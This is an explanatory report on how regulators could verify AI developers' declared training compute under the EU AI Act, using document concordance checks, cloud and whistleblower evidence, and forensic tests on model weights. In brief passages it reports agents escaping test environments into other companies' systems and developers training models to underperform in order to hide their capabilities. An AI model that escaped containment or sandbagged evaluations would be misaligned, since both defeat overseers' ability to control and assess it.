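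Shavit also argues that a smaller violation may not matter much. Research on scaling laws suggests that a model's loss falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. Doubling compute from 1e25 to 2e25 would then improve the loss by no more than doubling it from 5e24 to 1e25. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that small errors in reported compute may not matter much, because thresholds are meant to separate models whose compute differs by factors of ten.

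This argument is reasonable for average performance but weaker for dangerous abilities, which can appear more suddenly than one would expect from the loss. A factor of 2 is also about six months of growth in the largest training runs, if their compute increases fourfold a year. The European threshold has legal consequences at 1e25 FLOP, regardless of the difference in capability. A test that can only detect a k of 2 or more could miss the developer that declares 6.3e24 FLOP and uses 1e25, or one that declares 9.9e24 and uses 1.9e25.

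Shavit's remedy is to set the detection threshold at half the real limit. A verifier that wants to catch every run above 1e25 would look for runs that had passed 5e24. It would have to inspect about twice as many chips, and honest developers whose runs fell between the two figures, including the one that declared 6.3e24, would have to show that they had stopped before 1e25.

Agreements between rival states may need a wider safety margin. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that governments might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. They say that verification and enforcement should make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A treaty could combine this standard for the difficulty of cheating with Shavit's factor of 2, which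 limits how much cheating can go undetected. But if two governments accepted that violations of up to a factor of 2 could go undetected, they would have to set the treaty limit at half the amount of compute they feared.

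## What can a regulator check from documents?

A regulator without access to the model or the chips can ask the developer how it arrived at its compute figure. A training run has a model size, a token count, a number of chip hours and an electricity bill, which all grow with the amount of compute. A developer that falsifies one has to change the others to match. Erben and colleagues call comparing these figures a concordance check.

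### Three counts of the same run

The first count applies the formula 6 × N × D to each stage of training and adds up the results. Erben and colleagues want developers to supply the formula they used for each stage and the typical length of the training texts, which 6 × N × D leaves out.

The second count uses the number of chips and how long they ran. Complete logs would be unmanageable for the largest runs, since some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers submit averages for the whole run. A regulator could use these more easily than complete logs, but a developer could also fabricate them more easily.

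The third count starts from electricity. Suppose a run used 3.2 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip drew 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Dividing the two gives about 2.7 million chip hours, which the regulator can convert into FLOP as before. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. But if a developer estimated that figure from its chip hours, it isn't an independent check on them. Figures from company-wide environmental reports would be more independent, if they are detailed enough to separate the training run from the company's other energy use.

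The regulator then checks how far apart the estimates are. Counts made in good faith can differ by a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold, or a mismatch with other information the developer has disclosed, as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify each estimate and hand over the inputs.

A regulator can get a tighter limit than tenfold by assuming that the declared tokens and chip hours are both correct and calculating the utilisation they imply. Utilisation is usually 20 to 60 per cent, so a result of 5 or 90 per cent would need explaining.

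### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about one of its models for anyone to try this. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first count is therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3e24 FLOP

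which is a third of the European threshold.

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 for 16-bit numbers, about 989 trillion operations per second, the most those hours could have delivered is

2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion = about 9.5e24 FLOP

Dividing 3.3e24 by 9.5e24 gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent, which is plausible.

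The smaller details are also consistent. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, and the company says pre-training took less than two months. It also says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, which rules out one innocent reason for the counts to differ. Later stages of training added 124,000 chip hours, or about 5 per cent.

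The number format complicates the second count. DeepSeek trained the model with a mixture of formats, including 8-bit numbers, which typically double a chip's peak speed. Utilisation was only about 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak, slightly below the usual range. This isn't suspicious, because the chips did only part of the work in 8-bit numbers.

The number format matters more to a regulator that knows the chip hours but not the number of tokens. With 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, the 2.664 million hours imply between 1.9e24 and 5.7e24 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, they imply between 3.8e24 and 1.1e25 FLOP, a range that extends above the European threshold of 1e25. A regulator that assumed the faster 8-bit format, as Erben and colleagues advise, couldn't rule out a run above the threshold from the chip hours alone.

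### The dispute over DeepSeek's cost

DeepSeek calculated its disputed training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its total of 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Because the cost is derived from the chip hours, a regulator can't use it as separate evidence to check them, as it could have used an invoice.

Casper and colleagues object that the cost leaves out the training of a teacher model. DeepSeek-AI says that it used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach DeepSeek-V3 during post-training, and that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments. Both sides could be right, because DeepSeek gave the cost of the final run, while its critics want to know what it took to produce the model.

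A concordance check shows that the declared tokens and chip hours are compatible, but it can't settle this dispute, which is about work outside the run. If the chip hours, which DeepSeek also reported, are true, they limit how much larger the run could have been. At 60 per cent utilisation, the chips could have processed about 26 trillion tokens with 16-bit numbers (a k of 1.7), or about 51 trillion with 8-bit numbers throughout (a k of 3.5).

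### When every figure is false

Suppose a developer trained a model of the same design on 45 trillion tokens. This would take 1e25 FLOP, or about 8.1 million chip hours at the same utilisation. The developer wants to declare 14.8 trillion tokens, so k is about 3. The table shows what a regulator would calculate from different versions of the developer's documents, using the 16-bit peak.

| Declared tokens | Declared chip hours | Compute from tokens | Implied utilisation |
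|---|---|---|---|
| 45 trillion (true) | 8.1 million (true) | 1e25 FLOP | 35% |
| 14.8 trillion | 8.1 million (true) | 3.3e24 FLOP | 11% |
| 14.8 trillion | 4.6 million | 3.3e24 FLOP | 20% |
| 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 3.3e24 FLOP | 35% |

The developer in the second row understated its tokens but did not adjust its chip hours to match. Its two counts differ by a factor of about 3, so it would pass the tenfold test, but a utilisation of 11 per cent should prompt questions from the regulator. In the third row, the developer has hidden just enough chip hours to raise utilisation to the bottom of the usual range. In the last row, it has divided every figure by three, and its documents are as consistent as DeepSeek's.

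Erben and colleagues concede that a concordance check cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The regulator can only compare what the developer discloses. To confirm those disclosures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. The check is still worth doing because it takes few resources and catches mistakes and careless lies. A more careful liar would also have to falsify more records, some of which other companies may hold.

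### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. For billing and maintenance, these companies already record which chips a customer had and for how long. Heim and Koessler list this as an advantage of using compute as a regulatory measure, because a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing details of the customer's model.

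The records can help show what sort of work the customer was doing. A customer that had tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network for several weeks was probably training a large model. A cloud company could classify the work more precisely from the activity of individual machines or the whole cluster, for example with a machine learning program trained to recognise different workloads.

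They also show how much computing the customer could have done. The simplest estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Data on the traffic within and between chips would give a better estimate. Either way, the result is an upper bound on the compute used in any one training run, because the customer may have used some of the time to run experiments or serve its users.

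An upper bound is better for clearing a developer than for proving that it under-reported. If the developer that declared 2.66 million chip hours was billed for 2.9 million by its only supplier, its run can't have exceeded about 6.2e24 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of no more than 60 per cent. A bill for 8.1 million hours would be enough for the run it was hiding, but the developer could say that it spent the other 5.4 million on experiments. The regulator would then have to ask for records of those experiments.

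This only works if the regulator has the bills from every cloud company the developer used. A developer could rent 2.7 million hours from each of three companies, and each company's records would match the developer's declaration. Erben and colleagues point out that the records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or part of the same group. Google, for example, would be confirming its own figure.

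Developers that own their chips have no rental bill. DeepSeek-AI refers to "our cluster" and had to assume a rental price, which suggests that cloud records wouldn't have helped to check the compute reported for DeepSeek-V3. Regulators could ask chip makers to disclose large sales, but this would reveal only what a company owns. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Together, at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 1e25 FLOP in about 20 hours, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about the size of a particular run from knowing that Meta has them.

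The Commission also faces the problem that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. It would need to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments. The researchers suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. A dishonest developer could decline, but the Commission could treat the refusal as a reason to look more closely.

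### Employees who know the true figure

One person would find it hard to produce a consistent false report, because different people prepare the training data and run the cluster, and the finance department pays for the chips or the electricity. Any of them might notice if the reported compute were a third of the real figure.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a Whistleblower Tool through which people who work with AI developers can securely report possible violations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, promises to keep the reports confidential. Erben and colleagues want legal protection for whistleblowers to cover employees of cloud companies as well as those of developers.

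A tip can supply details missing from the documents, such as the name or start date of an undeclared run. The regulator can then ask for that run's records instead of asking whether the total is correct. But an informant can be mistaken. For example, an engineer who saw three large jobs on the cluster may not know that the developer discarded two of them, and people disagree about whether discarded runs count toward the total.

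Relying on tips alone would be unwise. At a small company, few people may know the total compute, and a larger company can divide the work so that each team sees only its own part. Most of the largest developers also have their engineers outside Europe, where employees may doubt that European law offers much protection against retaliation. Speaking up would be even more dangerous if a government were helping to hide the training run.

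### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 sets the fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as a sequence in which the Commission first asks for information, then evaluates the model, and finally orders the developer to act.

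Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The power to request other information matters because a proper compute check also needs utilisation logs, invoices and records of abandoned runs. It matters even more for open models, which are exempt from the duty to keep documentation if they fall below the threshold. A developer that falsely reported a figure below the threshold could therefore avoid having to keep the records that would expose it, but the Commission could still request the information.

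The article covers requests to the developer but does not mention cloud companies or electricity suppliers. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act gives legal authority to obtain cloud data. The Commission can ask a developer for its cloud invoices, but would be relying on the developer to hand over all of them.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a way for software to send the model questions) or other technical means, including source code. An implementing regulation that sets out the detailed procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft regulation also mentioned access to the model's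 weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. An evaluator with the weights could count the parameters directly rather than rely on the developer's figure.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently ignores an information request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. The article sets no lower maximum for refused requests, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

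Detailed questions are useful even when the regulator can't establish the true compute, because a developer that has understated its run must either admit it or give false answers about tokens, chips, dates and electricity. The Commission could fine it for any one of those false answers without proving that the model is above 1e25. It must first give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

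An official in California or New York would first have to obtain the compute figure, since neither state appears to collect it.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers reserved for when these are not enough. The Commission had held such talks for a year before it gained the power to fine developers.

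Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The AI Office sent the requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies because they had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests. The separate requests about safety covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release.

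In a November interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She said it had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although developers have a duty to report them. The press is much less likely to report a compute figure than a break-in at another company.

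The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The investigations would concern cyberattacks. The Commission says it has so far only requested information.

The AI Office will have to choose which developers to examine. Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed the voluntary code of practice can expect more requests, and more detailed ones, than signatories. He also describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Comparing a developer's totals takes little time, but checking the logs and invoices behind them takes specialists, who are also needed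 for the investigations into escaped agents.

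## Can the finished model show how much it was trained?

A developer can falsify its documents, but the model it releases comes from the real training run. Extra training changes both a model's answers and its weights, so a verifier who can send the model questions or obtain a copy of its weights might be able to estimate how many tokens the developer used.

### Working back from the loss

The most direct method uses a scaling law. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

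L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data would still have, since no model can predict every word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

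A verifier with the weights can count N and measure L. It can then rearrange the formula to find D:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

For a large modern model, the third term is tiny, so the result depends heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using data points from one of the original charts. They found that the original estimates fitted the data poorly, partly because the program searching for the best values had stopped too early. The table applies both sets of constants to the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. Its developer declares 15 trillion tokens, and the model would reach the European threshold at 23.8 trillion.

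| Constants | Loss at 15 trillion tokens | Loss at 23.8 trillion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.851 | 1.842 | 0.009 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.930 | 1.925 | 0.005 |

With the newer constants, the extra 8.8 trillion tokens reduce the loss by about a quarter of 1 per cent. A model that gave the correct next token a probability of 20 per cent would typically give it 20.1 per cent after the extra training.

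A verifier could measure a difference this small by testing the model on enough text. It is harder to know what loss an honest developer's model should have. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is six times the difference the verifier is looking for. Suppose the verifier measures a loss of 1.930. If the true E were 0.03 lower than the estimate, the formula would give 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. If E were 0.03 higher, it would give more than 50,000 trillion. These figures exaggerate the uncertainty, because errors in the other constants would partly cancel an error in E. But the two sets of constants predict losses for this model that differ by 0.08, even though they come from overlapping data.

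The formula also has to extrapolate a long way, because the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount declared here. The usual fitting procedure tries a grid of starting values and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the grid's limits and spacing "entirely heuristic".

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the original advice on dividing compute between model size and data, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, is robust. That advice is useful for planning a run. It doesn't depend on E, so it can be right even when the predicted loss is wrong.

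A verifier could get better constants by training a series of small models with the developer's data and code. But to estimate D to within 10 per cent, it would have to predict the large model's loss to within about 0.001. And a verifier with only the finished model wouldn't have the data and code.

### Why a better model may not have had more training

The constants describe one way of training, and developers keep finding better ways. A developer that removes poor text from its data can reach the same loss with fewer tokens. A verifier using the old constants would then infer that the developer had trained on more data than it declared.

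Better algorithms have the same effect. If improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a k of 1.6 corresponds to about six months of progress. A verifier that judged compute from test scores could easily mistake an honest developer with unusually good methods for one that had hidden more than a third of its training tokens.

Other estimates of progress are faster. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites the "Densing Law", according to which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. Li's example is a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks, which implies a halving only about every 11 months. These figures measure parameters, not compute, but they show how poorly researchers can convert a score into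 the resources used to achieve it.

Distillation weakens the link further, because the smaller model inherits abilities from its teacher. A verifier might be able to detect the relationship between the two models. Li describes a test that counts how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about obscure facts. The test can distinguish models that share weights from models trained separately, without access to either model's weights. It could lead a verifier to an undeclared earlier model, but it wouldn't reveal how many tokens that model was trained on.

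Good data, good algorithms and distillation make a model look more heavily trained than it was. A developer that under-reports its compute wants its model to look less trained, so it could train the model to do badly on questions that resemble a test, or give the verifier an earlier checkpoint and sell the later one. Choi and colleagues warn that audits based only on a model's answers have limited value because a developer can hide the model's capabilities.

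The verifier therefore has to check that it is testing the same model that customers use. In a 2025 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Li cites, 11 of 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not match those produced by Meta's published weights. The researchers needed only about ten answers to each prompt to detect this, but they had the correct weights for comparison.

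Test scores could still justify questions about a very large discrepancy. If a developer declared 1e23 FLOP and its model performed as well as recent models trained with 1e25, a regulator would have good reason to ask how. If the declared and actual compute differed by a factor (k) of 1.6, the scores would prove almost nothing.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

A verifier that can only send questions doesn't know N either. Li proposes estimating it from the number of obscure facts a model can recall. A model has to store facts like the year a little-known museum opened, because it can't work them out as it can the answer to a sum. Earlier research suggests that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

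Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models answered more of them correctly. This relationship did not noticeably change between older and newer models, whereas the relationship between size and reasoning scores did. When Li predicted each model's size from the results of the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The 90 per cent range extends about threefold in each direction, or roughly 23 billion to 210 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion.

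Any compute estimate based on this parameter count, N, would be at least as uncertain as N itself, and would still require a token count. Mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty, because compute depends on active parameters, while the score follows total parameters more closely. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones.

A developer could also make its model look smaller by deliberately training it to refuse questions it could answer. Li notes that models with heavy safety training already refuse some of these questions, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points, so Li treats their estimated sizes as lower bounds. The method is most useful for catching a company that claims its model is far smaller than the one it sells.

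### Counting training examples from the weights

Access to the weights allows a different kind of test. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) tried to determine how many images were used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. They studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

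Researchers first fine-tuned many copies of the model on known numbers of images. For each layer, they calculated the singular values of the added weights, which describe how strongly the layer changes its input in different directions. These values tended to be larger when there were fewer images, probably because the model had overfitted to them. To judge a new model, they find the most similar known example for each layer, then take the most common number of images among those examples as the estimate.

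| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% |

Some of these differences are smaller than a k of 1.6. For instance, 50 images are 1.25 times as many as 40. But the researchers kept the number of training steps the same as they varied the number of images, so a model fine-tuned on 10 images was trained on each one more often than a model fine-tuned on 50. The method therefore counts different images, while training compute depends on the total number of examples processed, including repeats.

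It also needs reference models trained in nearly the same way. Salama and colleagues could train these with little compute, and reached about 80 per cent accuracy in the middle range using a single set with one model for each possible answer. For a frontier language model, each reference would require another full training run. Salama and colleagues leave pre-training to future work.

In a test of one simple defence, adding mirror images of the pictures to the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy in the middle range from 86 to 60 per cent. A developer with a reason to mislead a regulator would have many other options.

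*WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a language model's training data from the model's weights. Its average error was about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2 Small, both small models by current standards. This method might expose a kind of text that the developer didn't declare, but it wouldn't detect a doubling of every kind, because the proportions would stay the same.

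*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examines a much newer model, Qwen3.8. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes these rows. Qwen's table includes 243 spare rows that no text can select, so they show what an untrained row looks like. The paper estimates how often rare tokens occurred in training by comparing their rows with those of tokens whose frequency is known.

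The result is a number of occurrences per trillion training tokens. Qwen's developer hasn't disclosed how many tokens the model was trained on, so the paper can only illustrate the scale using the 36 trillion reported for an earlier generation. A verifier wouldn't know the total either, since that is what it is trying to find.

### Does longer training make a model more fragile?

Another possible measure is how much a small change to the weights damages the model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but it scored 2 to 3 per cent lower on several tests after both had the same fine-tuning to follow instructions.

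They then trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage increased steadily with the number of training tokens. A verifier could run the same noise test on any model whose weights it had.

Scores after fine-tuning are a poor measure of how much a model was trained because they rise with training and then fall. The OLMo checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about as well after fine-tuning as the one trained on 1.5 trillion, so the same score can fit either token count. The decline also didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model would have only about 340 tokens per parameter even at 23.8 trillion tokens, so if that ratio is what matters, the model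 may show no decline.

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16) to save memory, offers a cleaner measurement because it slightly damages the model. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measures this damage in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and proposes using it to estimate how much a model was trained. The increase in loss was roughly proportional to D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens. Training on 1.6 times as many tokens (a k of 1.6) would therefore increase the damage by about 28 per cent, which is far easier to measure than a 0.25 per cent change in the loss.

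The experiments stopped at 12 billion parameters and 206 billion tokens, and extrapolating beyond that is unreliable. The published formula predicts that 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.2 once it had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, but the paper's own table of predictions gives about 17 trillion. The two predictions differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is larger than a k of 1.6.

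Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They argue that the earlier research mostly measured the effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, quantization damage stayed about the same for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate.

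They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and produced several finished versions by lowering the learning rate at different points, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. Quantization damaged these versions by similar amounts, so a verifier relying on that damage would have missed an eightfold difference in training compute (k = 8).

Token count can still have an effect. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training, as Springer and colleagues did in their small models, the damage did increase with the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also attribute the difficulty of fine-tuning heavily trained models to the falling learning rate. They argue that the falling rate makes a model's loss rise more sharply when its weights change slightly.

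A verifier would therefore need to know the learning rate at every stage, and because the weights don't record it, the verifier would have to trust the developer to report it. The developer could also change the result by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found made a model more resistant to quantization. Developers already do this to improve their models, so it wouldn't look suspicious. None of these experiments involved a developer trying to disguise the length of its training.

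### Traces of the order of the data

The most reliable of these tests looks for the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the text they saw last leaves the strongest trace. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to show that one model derives from another.

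The test needs a list of training texts in their original order. The tester takes a sample, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text, and checks whether the probabilities tend to be higher for later texts. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model is unrelated to that training run, there should be no such trend. The tester can therefore calculate exactly how likely a trend of a given strength would be by chance.

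The effect is very weak for any single text but clear over many. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 published models that other developers had fine-tuned from open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about 1 in 100 million or lower. The test largely failed to detect three models, but these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. None of the developers had fine-tuned their models to evade the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work against deliberate evasion.

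The test also exposed an apparently false statement about training data. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a version of a dataset with the duplicates removed. The order of the data strongly suggests that its developers used the version with duplicates. Nobody has claimed this was deliberate. A regulator could use the same method to check which dataset a developer had used.

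The test is much less useful for finding undeclared data. Suppose a developer trains on 24 trillion tokens and gives the verifier the correct order of 15 trillion of them. If it used the other 9 trillion first, or mixed them in throughout, later texts on the declared list would still tend to have higher probabilities, so the developer would pass. If it used them last, the trend would be weaker but might well survive, so the developer could well pass then too. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although they had to test the model on 256 million tokens.

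In principle, a verifier could estimate the amount of later training from how far the trend had faded. The researchers didn't try this, and the fading probably depends on the learning rate as well as the number of tokens.

A dishonest developer could also forge the list. The test assumes that the order was random and that nobody chose it to fit the finished model. After training, a developer could measure the probability the model assigns to each text in a false dataset and place the more probable texts later on the list. The model would then appear to have been trained on those texts in that order. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence that the developer fixed the order before training began.

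## How can a training record be checked without repeating the run?

Developers save checkpoints during training anyway, so they can give a verifier the history of a run as well as the finished model. This training record contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. A segment is the training between two successive checkpoints. A developer that claims 15 trillion tokens has to supply segments that add up to 15 trillion, and training on each segment's data must lead from one checkpoint to the next.

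### From proving ownership to proving what went in

The idea comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove that it had trained the model, and to let companies that hire other people's computers for training check the work. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which data points it used at each step, and a hash of those points. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash.

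The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the recorded one. Jia and colleagues tried this on small image-recognition models. When they repeated single steps of one model's training, the largest difference was about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the difference was 0.955 of that distance.

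Repeating a training run doesn't reproduce exactly the same weights, because rounding in the chips differs slightly each time and the differences build up over thousands of steps. A verifier that repeated an entire run would therefore use a great deal of compute and get an inconclusive answer. Repeating short stretches, each starting from a reported checkpoint, works better. Jia and colleagues found that using checkpoints saved about once per pass through the data, which developers often save anyway, kept the difference between the repeated and reported weights far smaller than in a full repeat.

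Other researchers later found cheap ways to forge records that passed the early schemes, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

Choi and colleagues set themselves a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The record has to show which data produced the model, even if the developer has ample compute to spend on a forgery. They split this into two conditions:

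- **Faithfulness:** if training on the declared data could not have produced the reported checkpoints, the verifier should be able to tell.
- **Uniqueness:** the developer must be unable to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights.

A record can meet the first condition and fail the second. The developer described earlier, for example, secretly trained a model with 8e24 FLOP, continued training it with another 4e24, and declared only the second run. A verifier could repeat every declared segment and find nothing wrong, because the segments are all genuine, but the developer falsely claimed that the run began from random weights.

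### Repeating one segment

The retraining check tests faithfulness directly. Call the checkpoint at the start of a segment W₀ and the reported checkpoint at its end W₁. The verifier starts from W₀, trains on the declared data with the declared settings, and gets its own end point, V. It then calculates

error = distance(V, W₁) ÷ average of distance(V, W₀) and distance(W₁, W₀)

The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. For example, suppose the reported checkpoint is 10 units from the start, the verifier's is 10.4 units from the start, and the two are 0.51 units apart. The error is 0.51 divided by the average of the first two distances, 10.2, which gives 0.05.

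The gap is divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment because some segments move them much further than others. A gap of 0.51 is small if the weights moved by 10 units, but it is about half the movement if they moved by 1.

The verifier also needs a tolerance, because even honestly reported segments never reproduce perfectly. To set it, the verifier can train the same segment several times on the declared data and measure how much the results differ. If they usually differ by 0.02 to 0.04, an error of 0.3 needs an explanation. A tighter tolerance catches more false records but also flags more honest ones. Choi and colleagues treat a failed check as strong evidence of a false record but suggest further retraining to confirm it.

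*OVIG* (2026) points out that many checks of this kind reduce a whole segment to one distance at its end. A large distance can show that something in the segment was wrong, but not what. The cause could be extra data, missing data or a false learning rate, so the verifier would have to investigate further to find out whether the compute figure was affected.

### Choosing segments at random

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to choose a few. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier retrains q segments at random, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is

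1 − (1 − f)^q

If half of the segments are false (f = 0.5), the chance that five checks find at least one false segment is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 per cent. The chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent, if one segment in a hundred is false (f = 0.01).

| Share of segments that are false | 5 checks | 30 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
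| 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

These figures assume that the record has many segments and that the retraining check detects every false segment it is applied to. If it detected only 80 per cent of them, five checks on a record with half its segments false would find at least one false segment about 92 per cent of the time.

The formula depends on how many segments are false, not on how much data the developer hid. With 1,000 segments and a k of 1.6, the developer hid 600 segments' worth of data. If it spread that data evenly, every segment is false and a single check might expose the discrepancy. If it packed all the hidden data into 10 segments, random checks would probably miss them, but each would contain 61 times its declared data.

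A segment like that should move the weights unusually far. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier calculate how far the weights moved in every segment, which takes no training, and retrain any that stand out. The verifier also retrains some random segments, because if a developer inflated every segment, none would stand out. Jia and colleagues selected only the segments with the largest movements in each pass through the data, which suited their aim of catching forgers trying to save compute.

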